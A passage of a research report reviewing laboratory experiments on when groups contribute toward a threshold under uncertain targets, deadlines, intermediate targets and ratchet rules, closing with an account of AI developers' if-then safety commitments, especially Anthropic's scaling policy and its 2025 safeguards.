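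The result for a single loss at an unknown time is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Total contributions were similar to those in the last-round game. Abou Chakra and colleagues write in the main text that the timing differed and that acting quickly did better, but in the results caption they describe the random-round and last-round cases as qualitatively similar. The case for early action is therefore stronger for repeated losses than for uncertainty about the date alone. An AI developer with an if-then commitment does not know when the trigger will come, so the weaker result, for a single loss at an unknown time, may be more relevant. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found in the laboratory that an uncertain end date prompted early generosity but also a more uneven division of payments.

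### What simulated players leave out

Each player in the multi-round simulations follows a fixed rule, without thinking about the game. The rule sets the player's payment in a round according to whether the account has passed a certain level. The program plays many games, copies the rules that earned the most, and introduces occasional random changes. After thousands of generations, the common rules are those that do well against the other rules still in use.

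Simulations are a good way to test whether a pattern can last among self-interested players. They show that delay does not require confusion or even foresight, since it can spread because late payers earn more. Researchers can also change one rule at a time, such as the cap on payments, and see whether the timing changes. They cannot use simulations to learn how many people will wait or what those people are thinking.

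Hilbe and colleagues found that their simulated players delayed more than the students in the 2008 experiment, and suggested several reasons. The students could react to individual payments as well as the total. They played only once, so they had no chance to learn the benefits of waiting. They may also have disliked losses or felt obliged to pay a fair amount each round. Some such motive must have influenced them, because they paid considerable sums even at 10% risk, where paying made no financial sense. If these explanations are right, people who play repeatedly should learn to delay more.

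The simulations also overestimate how often groups succeed. When Wicker simulated the game that his laboratory groups played, the simulated groups reached the target about 95% of the time, while the real groups reached it 53% of the time. The timing of payments did not match either. However, the simulation correctly predicted how players would respond when Wicker made early contributions count for more. Both the students and the simulated players paid more in the early rounds and less in the later ones.

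## Experiments in which the threshold or the deadline is unknown

In the standard game, players know the threshold, the deadline, how much they could lose and how likely they are to lose it if they fall short. People who face real dangers seldom know all of this. Experimenters have therefore left players unsure about the size of the loss, the threshold or when the game ends. They have also varied how steeply the risk falls as contributions increase.

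### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied the first two kinds of uncertainty with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a group total and pledge a number of chips, but they bought their chips in a single round, so they had no opportunity to delay.

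In some groups the loss was a random sum between €10 and €20, and in others the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200 chips. A spinning wheel determined these values after the players had contributed.

| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Location of the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
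| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a one-in-five chance, and all four lost.

The difference comes from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips. The 150th chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15, or at least €10 if the size of the loss is uncertain. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. The same chip lowers the chance of a €15 loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The buyer also gets back €0.05 on every chip, for a total of €0.20 on €1 spent.

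The ten players together get €2 from that chip, so the group should keep buying. If everyone bought all 20 of their chips, each player would end with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But a player who then chose not to buy their ten expensive chips would gain €8 and cost each of the others €2. When the threshold is known, players mainly need to agree on a plan that suits everyone, but when it is uncertain over a wide range, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

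Pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, players pledged slightly more on average, but at least three-quarters bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Their guesses about the threshold averaged close to the true midpoint of 150, so they had not misjudged the odds.

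### How much uncertainty is too much?

The same arithmetic shows how narrow the range must be for paying to make sense. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. Buying an expensive chip is worthwhile for the player if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means that R can be at most about 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on either side of this line. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups bought enough to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range was widened to between 140 and 160, cooperation failed and all ten groups suffered the loss.

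Where that line falls depends on the stakes. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, contributing would make sense for a range of up to about 158 chips. So a wide range prevents cooperation only when it is wide relative to what each player could lose.

### Ten rounds towards an unknown target

An experiment needs several rounds to show how an unknown threshold affects timing. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) used the familiar six-player game over ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money, and players could propose a total contribution for the group before rounds one and six.

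Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. The last ten knew the 13 values but not how likely each was. For these groups, a participant in another room had decided how many balls of each value would go into the bag for the final draw, without knowing what the balls were for.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups reaching €100 | Groups reaching €120 |
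|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | €121.20 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The probability of each value | €101.40 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Only the possible values | €83.00 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All three sets of groups began close to the even schedule, with average first-round totals of €11.80, €11.60 and €10.60. Payments then rose over time in the groups that knew the threshold, so these groups paid slightly late, and all of them succeeded. The other groups paid a larger share of their total early, but only because their payments fell as the game went on.

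Part of this reduction was reasonable. When all 13 values are equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by paying €100, which gives it a 46% chance of success. The average group paid almost exactly that, so falling short of €120 was no mistake. Even so, each member could expect at most €12, compared with €20 when the threshold was known.

An earlier version of the study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), included ten groups for which the possible thresholds clustered around €120. The best plan for each group was to pay €120, but only two groups did so. Uncertainty evidently changed which plan was best and also made a good plan harder to carry out. In simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen, an uncertain target also lowered the success rate.

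Early payments predicted later ones when the threshold was unknown. In the 2014 paper's 20 groups with an unknown threshold, each extra euro paid in the first round was associated with about €5.65 more over the other nine rounds, controlling for the group's first proposal. Among the groups that did not know the probabilities, the least generous group paid €6 in round one and €26 overall, while the most generous paid €14 and €118. Groups that knew the threshold showed the opposite pattern, because those that paid little at first caught up later.

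Players who know the threshold can work out how much they still have to pay, whatever the others have done. Players who don't know it seem to base their payments on what others pay. In the questionnaire, 40% of the players who did not know the probabilities said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 3% of those with a known threshold. As in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, though, generous players may account for both the early and the later payments.

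### Warnings halfway through

An unknown threshold does not always reduce payments. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a larger experiment with 150 groups of five players, 25 groups in each condition. Each player had 40 tokens and could pay up to four per round for ten rounds. Groups paid about as much when the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens as when it was exactly 100. But they paid less when it lay between 100 and 200 than when it was exactly 150.

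An uncertain threshold can hurt a group even if it contributes as much as it would with a known one. A group that contributes 100 tokens is sure to reach a threshold of 100, but has only an even chance of reaching one that could be anywhere between 50 and 150.

They mainly wanted to know what happens when better information arrives late. In the team's previous experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, some groups received a surprise warning halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% sharply raised payments and more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss.

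In the new experiment, the warning also raised the expected threshold. Groups that had been aiming at a threshold between 50 and 150 learned after round five that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Payments rose sharply in both cases, and in the second half of the game these groups paid more than groups that had known from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Over the whole game, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of groups in total payments.

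The payment cap explains much of this. Five players can pay at most 100 tokens in five rounds. A group on schedule for the original average of 100 would have 50 tokens at halftime, so it could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in every remaining round. The warning removed most of the uncertainty when the group had almost no room left to catch up.

### An unknown last round

Uncertainty about the deadline has a different effect. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared their 12 groups whose game always ended after round ten with 29 groups that did not know when the game would end. For 14 of these 29 groups, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after round eight and after every later round. For the other 15, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after round six and after every later round. Players knew these rules and that the game would last ten rounds on average. The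 target and the risk stayed the same.

Players contributed earlier when the deadline was uncertain, and earlier still when the game could end after round six. In the first uncertain version, groups contributed close to 15 units a round, enough to reach the target by round eight, when the game could first end. In the second, a group needed to contribute 20 of a possible 24 units a round to be equally safe, and most groups contributed less. Successful groups reached the target in round eight on average in both uncertain versions, but only in the last round when the deadline was fixed.

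This did not make groups more successful. Eight of the 12 groups with a fixed deadline reached the target, compared with nine of 14 and seven of 15 in the uncertain versions. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

An uncertain deadline makes the task harder, but paying early roughly made up for the danger that the game would end early. According to the round counts that Fernández Domingos and colleagues give in their preprint, only six of the 14 groups and two of the 15 played a tenth round. A group paying 12 units a round needs ten rounds, so at most eight of the 29 groups could have succeeded on the even schedule, but 16 succeeded.

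In successful groups with an uncertain deadline, players tended to pay more after a round in which the others had paid more. In successful groups with a fixed deadline, players if anything tended slightly to make up for one another's low payments. Waiting to make up for low payments is risky when the game may end before the next round.

Contributions also became less equal. Among players in successful groups, 44% paid exactly the fair share when the deadline was fixed. This fell to 31% when the game could end as early as round eight and to 19% when it could end as early as round six. Some players reacted to the risk of an early end by paying more, which allowed others to pay less.

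### A risk that falls gradually

A 2017 experiment tested what happens when each payment lowers the risk a little, instead of all the risk disappearing when the group reaches the target. It involved 33 groups of students in Germany, 11 under each of three rules, and otherwise followed the usual game.

| Risk of losing everything | Average total | Groups reaching €120 | Average take-home |
|---|---|---|---|
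| 90% for any total below €120 | €119.80 | 7 of 11 | €12.40 |
| 90% below €80, then falling steadily to zero at €120 | €111.60 | 1 of 11 | €17.40 |
| Falling steadily from 90% at €0 to zero at €120 | About €87 | 0 of 11 | €16.80 |

Players knew the risk at every total. But because the risk fell steadily as the total rose, they faced the same odds as if they had a 90% risk of loss for missing a hidden threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €120. This makes the lower payments less surprising. Under the falling-risk rule, players who cared only about their own earnings and split the cost equally would pay about €23 in total, while the group would do best by paying about €113. The students came much closer to €113 than to €23.

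Groups also took longer to build up the account when the risk fell steadily from the start. They collected their first €80 in round 8.9 on average, compared with round 7.3 under the sharp threshold, though mostly because they paid less throughout the game.

Groups under the gradual rules paid less than those under the sharp threshold, and only one of the 22 reached €120. But their risk of losing everything was lower, at about 19% and 24% on average under the two rules, compared with about 33% under the sharp threshold, and people took home more money. Four groups under the sharp threshold fell short, most of them narrowly, and all four lost their savings, whereas a near miss under the gradual rules still greatly reduced the risk.

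### Harm that builds up slowly

People may also wait because the damage is slow to appear. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024), in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, studied this in a game with no threshold, where players had to hold back from causing harm. In each of 20 rounds, each of a group's four members could contribute up to 15 points to a shared harm. A point earned the contributor 9 cents after costs and eventually cost every member 3 cents, so the group lost 12 cents for every 9 cents the contributor gained.

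In the fast version, 90% of the harm from a point arrived in the same round, compared with only 10% in the slow version, where the rest followed over later rounds. A final deduction made the total harm the same in both versions. If everyone contributed the maximum, players would first make a loss in round 1 of the fast version and round 14 of the slow version.

The 192 people who played in groups contributed about 1.2 points more per round when harm was slow, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harmful contributions grew significantly faster when harm was slow, by about 0.30 points a round compared with 0.24. The researchers had explained the delayed harm in advance and tested everyone's understanding, so the difference did not depend on hiding information.

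Personal experience seems to have mattered more than the explanation. Players' contributions fell by about two points after their first round with a loss, but this reduction shrank over the next few rounds and had largely disappeared after four. These losses came later in the slow version, which Egberts and colleagues think explains the faster growth in harm. That is plausible, but the losses depended on how the group had behaved, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two randomly assigned versions.

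Some players also found the problem hard to think through. Another 60 people each played with three computer players that copied their last move, so the best plan was to hold back until the final round. Only ten of 30 people followed this plan exactly in the fast version, and five of 30 in the slow one.

### Paying earlier and doing better

Of the unknowns in these experiments, only an uncertain end date clearly led players to pay earlier. When harm was slow, restraint weakened over time, and a late warning shifted payments into the second half of the game. Wide uncertainty about the threshold usually reduced total payments, as did a risk that fell gradually. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, at least when even the smallest possible loss was well worth avoiding.

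Timing alone is therefore a poor measure of success. A group may pay more towards the end because it is catching up with a known target, or pay most in the first few rounds because it is becoming discouraged later. An uncertain deadline can get people to pay sooner and still leave them no safer than a fixed one, because they have less time to pay. None of these experiments combined an unknown threshold with an unknown end date, although AI developers don't know exactly which capabilities will prove dangerous or when they will appear.

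## Experiments with intermediate targets and rewards for paying early

An organiser who wants a group to pay sooner can keep the final deadline and add an earlier one. If the six players in the standard game must together have paid €60 by the end of round five or suffer a loss, they have a reason to keep to the even schedule. Payments towards this intermediate target also count towards the final one, so a group that intends to reach €120 loses nothing by paying on time.

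Experimenters have tested games with one intermediate target and with four. Others have made early payments count for more or barred players from lowering their payments. These rules clearly changed when people paid, but few made groups more likely to succeed.

### One target at the halfway point

A 2011 experiment with 57 groups of six combined an intermediate target with differences in wealth. Each player had operating funds and a separate endowment. They could contribute only from their operating funds, and they kept whatever was left of these even if the group failed. If the group had not collected €120 after ten rounds, its members had a 90% chance of losing their endowments. Rich players had €40 in operating funds and a €60 endowment, and poor players had half as much of each.

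About half of the groups also had to collect €60 by the end of round five. If they fell short, there was a 20% chance of a "climate event" in each of the next five rounds. Each event cost every player 10% of their operating funds and endowment. A group that missed the intermediate target would face one event on average and had a 67% chance of at least one.

Rich players had much more to gain from success than poor players. If everyone paid €20, a rich player would end with €80, compared with an expected €46 if nobody paid. A poor player would end with €30 instead of an expected €23, but would have to spend all of their operating funds. Six poor players together had exactly €120 to contribute, so a single climate event would leave them unable to reach the final target.

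| Members of the group | Reached €120 without an intermediate target | Reached €120 with one |
|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Three rich and three poor | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Six poor players | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |

The intermediate target strongly affected when groups paid. Groups with the target paid a lot from the start, peaked in round five and then cut back. Payments later recovered in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor ones. Nearly all the mixed groups with the target had €60 by halftime. The published significance tests are consistent with 11 of 12 mixed groups reaching €60 by then with the target and two of 12 without it, and with five of nine poor groups reaching it with the target and none of eight without it.

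The gain in final success was much smaller. Only one more mixed group succeeded, and even the increase of three among the poor groups could be due to chance. At least three mixed groups and two poor groups must have met the halfway target and then failed to collect the other €60.

Among mixed groups that failed, those with the intermediate target came closer to the final target, collecting €113 on average instead of €97.20. (The published account attributes these averages to five and four groups respectively, but the counts appear to be swapped. Every group's total is an even number of euros, so four groups cannot average €97.20.) Coming closer didn't help their members, who had spent about €2.60 more each and faced the same 90% risk.

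Rich players in the mixed groups seem to have made up for it when their poorer partners paid little. In the first five rounds, the less the poor half of a group paid, the more the rich half paid, but only when there was an intermediate target. This is partly arithmetic, because in any group that stops close to €60, one half must pay more if the other pays less. But the rich players in mixed groups also paid more than those in all-rich groups.

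The researchers concluded that people cooperate more readily to avert a near danger than a distant one. Their results support this for the first five rounds. After that, only the final target remained, and the players treated it much as other groups had.

### Four targets with fixed or rising losses

If the effort fades once a target has passed, more targets might keep it going. Milinski and Innocenti tested this in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. In Nottingham, 540 students in 90 groups of six played the usual 90% game in pounds. Thirty groups served as controls, and the other 60 had to be on the even schedule after rounds two, four, six and eight.

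In 30 of these groups, every player lost £1 each time the group missed an intermediate target. In the other 30, the loss rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16. Everyone in a group lost the same amount, however much they had contributed.

Unlike the control groups, which paid late, these groups paid in bursts, as players learned to pay before a target was checked and save money afterwards. With the fixed £1 loss, payments exceeded the required £12 a round only in rounds two and six, just before a target fell due, and dropped immediately after. With rising losses, they exceeded £12 in rounds three, four, six and eight, then fell sharply in the last two rounds.

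Most groups still missed at least one target. Of the 30 groups with fixed losses, nine met all four targets, seven missed one, six missed two, six missed three and two missed all four. With rising losses, 12 of 30 groups met all four. Milinski and Innocenti list the combinations of losses for the other 18, which show which targets those groups missed.

| Due after round | Sum required | Loss for each player | Groups with rising losses that missed it |
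|---|---|---|---|
| Two | £24 | £1 | 13 of 30 |
| Four | £48 | £4 | 6 of 30 |
| Six | £72 | £8 | 7 of 30 |
| Eight | £96 | £16 | 6 of 30 |

When the loss for missing a target rose during the game, groups missed the first target about twice as often as the later ones, which suggests that players paid attention to the size of the loss. Suppose a group is £2 short in round two. A player who fills the gap saves only £1, so it is worth doing only if they expected to pay that £2 later anyway. In round eight, filling the same gap saves the player £16. The 30 groups with rising losses missed 32 of their 120 intermediate targets, and those with fixed losses missed 45.

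Neither version helped groups reach £120. At most 70% of the 30 control groups succeeded. Milinski and Innocenti found similar success rates in the other two conditions. Players with rising losses also took home noticeably less money.

If 21 of the 30 control groups succeeded, another condition would have needed 28 successes for a statistically significant improvement. The results therefore make a large improvement unlikely, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a moderate one, such as an increase from 70% to 85%.

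### How a penalty can use up the money for the target

The rising losses had a drawback, because they came out of the money players needed for contributions. Six players start with £240 between them. If they miss all four intermediate targets, they lose £29 each, or £174 in total. That leaves at most £66 for contributions, so they can no longer reach £120.

Missing only the last two targets has the same effect, because it costs the group £144 and leaves at most £96 to contribute over the whole game. One group did this and three others missed every target, so all four inevitably failed.

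A near miss in round eight is especially wasteful. A group that has contributed £94 is only £2 short of the £96 target, but its members lose £96 between them, more than they have contributed so far. The loss also leaves the least money with the people whom the group needs most. Someone who has paid £20 has £4 left after losing £16, enough for one more full payment, while a free rider who has paid £4 still has £20.

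On average, each player lost £6.30 with rising losses and £1.50 with fixed ones. The 26 groups that avoided the two worst combinations of losses lost an average of £3 per player, so a few groups accounted for much of the total loss. After those groups started badly, the intermediate targets made their failure certain.

Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014), in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?*, studied an even harsher penalty. A group that missed an intermediate target, or milestone, could lose everything immediately, before the final deadline. They varied the size of the milestones, the return on contributions and the risk of loss. The milestones had some effect but did not guarantee that groups reached their targets.

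This kind of penalty gives players a strong reason to meet a milestone that they think is within reach. But if they expect to miss it, they have a reason to hold on to their money, because they may not survive long enough for an early payment to be useful. In the working-paper version, Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2010) had nature in mind as the source of the penalties, but noted that their analysis could apply to other regulators.

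### Did free riders cause the failures?

Milinski and Innocenti offer a different explanation for why intermediate targets made no difference. They divide players into fair players, who paid at least £20 over the game, and free riders, whom they call "extortioners". About a third of the players in each condition were free riders: 65 of the 180 control players, 65 players with fixed losses and 60 with rising losses.

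On this account, free riders decide early to pay little and stick to it whatever the penalties. The fair players' best response is to make up the difference, since they would otherwise probably lose their savings. Over half of the fair players in both conditions with intermediate targets paid more than £20. Fair players can cover for one or two free riders, but rarely for four or five. One control group succeeded with four free riders only because its two fair players paid £40 and £28.

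If so, whether a group succeeds depends mainly on how many free riders it happens to contain, and intermediate targets don't change that number. Missed targets along the way are then a symptom of free riding. Several findings fit this account. Players' first-round payments predicted their totals fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. Groups with more free riders failed more often, and fair players paid more when they had more free riders to cover for.

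Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Milinski and Innocenti classified players by their final totals. A group that ends below £120 must contain at least one player who paid less than £20, and therefore at least one free rider. Someone who paid £2 a round for eight rounds and then gave up on a hopeless group would also count as a free rider. The finding that free riders were equally common in all three conditions largely restates that the intermediate targets did not change total payments much.

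The correlations are also consistent with many people changing their minds during the game. Groups missed fewer of the expensive targets, so somebody in them probably responded to the penalties, even if the free riders did not. Researchers could test the explanation better by identifying free riders in a separate game before assigning them to groups.

Intermediate targets also led some groups to pay more than they needed to, which did not make them any safer. Among groups that overshot the final target by at least £2, the average excess was £4.60 in the control condition, £6.77 with fixed losses and £8.57 with rising losses. Milinski and Innocenti think that fair players were insuring themselves against low payments by the others. Players chose their payments simultaneously, so several people could fill the same gap.

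### Making early payments count for more

Penalties take money from a group that is already behind. Wicker tried a reward instead. In his experiment, 60 groups of five played for nine rounds. Each player started with 36 units, worth €0.50 per unit, and could pay up to four units a round. Each group needed to pay 90 units in total to avoid a 70% risk of its members losing their savings.

In half of the groups, every unit counted equally. In the other half, a unit counted as 1.5 in the first three rounds, as one in the next three and as half in the last three. A player who paid two units in every round would still be credited with 18, the fair share, but a group could reach the target more cheaply by paying early. If everyone paid four units in each of the first three rounds and then stopped, the group would reach the target of 90, and each player would have paid 12 units and kept 24 instead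 of 18.

| Group averages, in units | All payments count equally | Early payments count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in rounds one to three | 27.7 | 38.4 |
| Paid in rounds four to six | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Paid in rounds seven to nine | 25.8 | 16.1 |
| Total paid | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Total credited to the account | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| Groups reaching 90 | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Take-home per player | 13.1 | 14.9 |

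The reward worked from the first round, before players could react to one another. Only 2% of players paid nothing in that round, compared with 9% when all payments counted equally, and the average payment was 2.63 units instead of 1.85.

With the reward, groups paid slightly less in total but were credited with about nine more units. Almost all of this gain came from the change in timing. If they had paid at a nearly constant rate, as the other groups did, they would have been credited with only about 82 units under the same weights.

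The success rate was 63% with the reward and 53% without it, a difference of three groups that could easily be due to chance. The reward also made it harder for groups that hadn't started early to catch up. In the last three rounds, five players could add at most 30 units to the account, half as many as in the ordinary game.

Players did earn more with the reward, and the difference was statistically significant. Expected earnings are a better measure than actual earnings, which depend partly on which failing groups happened to keep their savings. Wicker calculates expected earnings of 18.1 units with the reward and 16.7 without it, but he counts 70% of a failing group's savings, although its members had only a 30% chance of keeping them. The corrected figures are about 15.2 and 12.5 units, so the advantage of the reward is larger than he reports.

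Part of that advantage was built into the rules, because money paid early bought more. Whether a similar reward would help outside the laboratory depends on whether early action achieves more there. If an organiser only announced that early payments counted for more, without changing what they achieved, the account would reach 90 sooner but the group would end up with less actual protection.

### The ratchet effect

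Another way to counter delay is to let a group start small and require its members to do more over time. But people who expect the requirements to rise may start smaller than they otherwise would. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They first discussed it in planned economies, where a manager who did well one year could expect a higher target the next.

It also occurs in markets. Japanese regulators required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best model in a base year. Amano and Ohashi found that manufacturers responded by holding back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient sets.

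Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, looked for the ratchet effect in a public goods game with 340 participants in Magdeburg. The game had no threshold and no final disaster. In each of five rounds, each member of a four-person group received 100 units and chose how many to contribute. A selfish player would do best by contributing 15 units a round, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 90. Each group played this five-round game five times.

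Some groups could pay whatever they liked in each round. In others, no player could pay less than they had in the previous round. In a third set of groups, each player had to pay more every round. Gallier and Sturm measured cooperation on a scale where 0% means everyone pays the selfish 15 units and 100% means everyone pays 90.

| Rule for each player's payments | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round five | Average |
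|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Never less than the round before | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Always more than the round before | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Both ratchet rules made payments rise over time, as intended, but payments started much lower than in groups with free choice. By the last round, groups with a ratchet were paying only slightly more than the others. Over five rounds, groups contributed an average of 897 units with free choice, 635 when payments could not fall and 604 when they had to rise.

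Simple self-interest doesn't explain the loss. A purely selfish player would pay 15 units in every round with free choice and could do the same when payments cannot fall. Under the strictest rule, the player would start at 13 units and rise to 17, for the same total. The people who changed their behaviour would otherwise have started generously.

Players had good reason to be careful under the ratchet. A player who pays 50 units and sees the others pay 15 must go on paying at least 50 until the game ends, whereas with free choice they could cut their payment in the next round. Schelling's argument for small steps depends on being able to stop when the other side fails to pay, which a ratchet prevents.

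Gallier and Sturm found some support for this explanation in how players changed their behavior between five-round games. With a ratchet, people who had paid more than the rest of their group reduced their cooperation in the next game by about seven percentage points under the milder rule and nine under the stricter one, after controlling for how much they had paid before. With free choice, the reduction was less than one point. The researchers did not randomly assign who would pay more than their group, so other differences between players may have contributed.

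Commitments that can only go up don't always reduce contributions. Gallier and Sturm describe earlier experiments by Dorsey and by Kurzban and colleagues in which players could revise their pledges continuously until a round ended, and only the final pledge counted. Groups contributed more when pledges could rise but not fall. Players could raise their pledges a little at a time while watching the others, and each round started from zero, so a generous pledge did not bind anyone in later rounds.

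Ye and colleagues also got a favourable result with thresholds that rose on a fixed schedule. Everyone in a group had to pay the required amount to earn a return, and groups did especially well when the requirement started low and gradually increased. In the Magdeburg game, each player's contributions set their own future minimum. Ye and colleagues' players had no reason to hold back at the start, because paying early could not raise what they had to pay later.

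### A floor that everyone must respect

If fear of being exploited causes the low start, a guarantee that others will also pay should help. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a step before each five-round game. Every player proposed a minimum payment, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for the whole group in round one. After that, nobody could lower their payments.

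With a binding floor, a player loses nothing by proposing the ideal 90 units. If somebody else proposes 20, the floor is 20 and nobody has to pay more. If everyone proposes 90, they all pay 90 and the group earns as much as it can. In a second version the floor was only a recommendation, so players could agree on a high minimum and then pay less.

The researchers ran new sessions online and combined them with the Magdeburg groups that had played under the same rules, for a total of 116 groups. They found no significant difference in cooperation between the online and laboratory sessions.

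| Rule | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in the fifth game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 46% | 31% | 38% |
| Payments cannot fall | 35% | 19% | 25% |
| Payments cannot fall, recommended floor | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Payments cannot fall, binding floor | 42% | 55% | 49% |

The binding floor roughly doubled cooperation compared with the ratchet alone, from 24.5% to 49.3%. Its advantage over free choice was about 11 percentage points and statistically less certain. Players still proposed far less than they should have. The binding floor averaged about 32% on the cooperation scale, or roughly 39 units, and players added a little more.

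In the first game, groups with a recommended floor cooperated slightly more than groups with a binding one, so enforcement might have seemed unnecessary if the experiment had ended there. Then some players paid less than the agreed minimum, and others responded by lowering their own payments. By the fifth game, the average first payment was below the floor that the group had just chosen. Over all five games, Alt and colleagues found no significant difference between having a recommended floor and having no floor.

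Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) reported in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* that participants cooperated more when they made voluntary commitments more often. Milinski and Innocenti contrast this with their own intermediate targets. In their view, repeated voluntary decisions let people show that they are reliable, whereas an outside penalty that hits everyone equally does not.

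### Timing and results compared

The first four rows of the table below concern games with a final threshold. The last two concern games without one, so their results are total contributions or cooperation rates, not success rates.

| Rule | Effect on timing | Effect on the final result |
|---|---|---|
| €60 due by round five | Payments peaked in round five, then fell | 19 of 29 groups reached €120, compared with 15 of 28 without the rule |
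| Four targets, £1 loss for each miss | Payments rose briefly before two of the targets | Success rate similar to the control groups |
| Four targets, losses rising from £1 to £16 | Payments rose before the later targets and fell sharply at the end | Success rate similar to the control groups, with lower earnings |
| Early payments count 1.5 times, late ones half | Groups paid 39% more in the first three rounds and 38% less in the last three | 19 of 30 groups succeeded, compared with 16 of 30, and earnings were higher |
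| Payments cannot fall | Players started much lower and paid more over time | Total contributions 29% lower than with free choice |
| Payments cannot fall, binding floor | Players started higher than with the ratchet alone | Cooperation of 49%, compared with 25% for the ratchet alone |

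## What happened to AI developers' if-then commitments, 2023 to 2026

The evidence on if-then commitments comes mostly from documents in which AI companies describe their own conduct. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to different safety rules, as experimenters do with groups in the contribution game. For each commitment, it helps to know when the company defined the trigger, when signs of the capability appeared, when the safeguards were working, and whether the company changed the rule in between.

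Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough information to establish, at least roughly, when these steps happened. But there are few cases and no comparison group of similar companies without commitments, so the dates are not enough to establish what the commitments caused. Both companies also chose what to disclose and had reasons to present themselves as careful.

### Anthropic acts before it has proof

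Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The policy's central promise, as the research organisation GovAI describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

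Anthropic started work before the trigger was met. In October 2024, it described its plans for ASL-3 on its policy updates page and reported that its teams were already building the safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material.

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about 20 months after defining the level, without having established that any model needed them. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a large trial of people doing real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took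 so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

A developer that waits for proof under these conditions will always act one model too late. Anthropic avoided this delay by treating serious doubt as enough reason to act. Its safeguards had been in use for 16 months when it judged, in September 2026, that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons. This is the clearest example of timely action on record.

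It is less clear that Anthropic met its original standard, because it had loosened several of the rules by then. In October 2024 it dropped its sixfold buffer, saying nobody could confidently predict the right buffer. It also admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that buffer. It raised the longest permitted interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

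In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees set on stealing a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic did not yet have to meet the standard.

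Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, which the blog ai.rud.is highlighted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. A safeguard may therefore not fully work until well after a company activates it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

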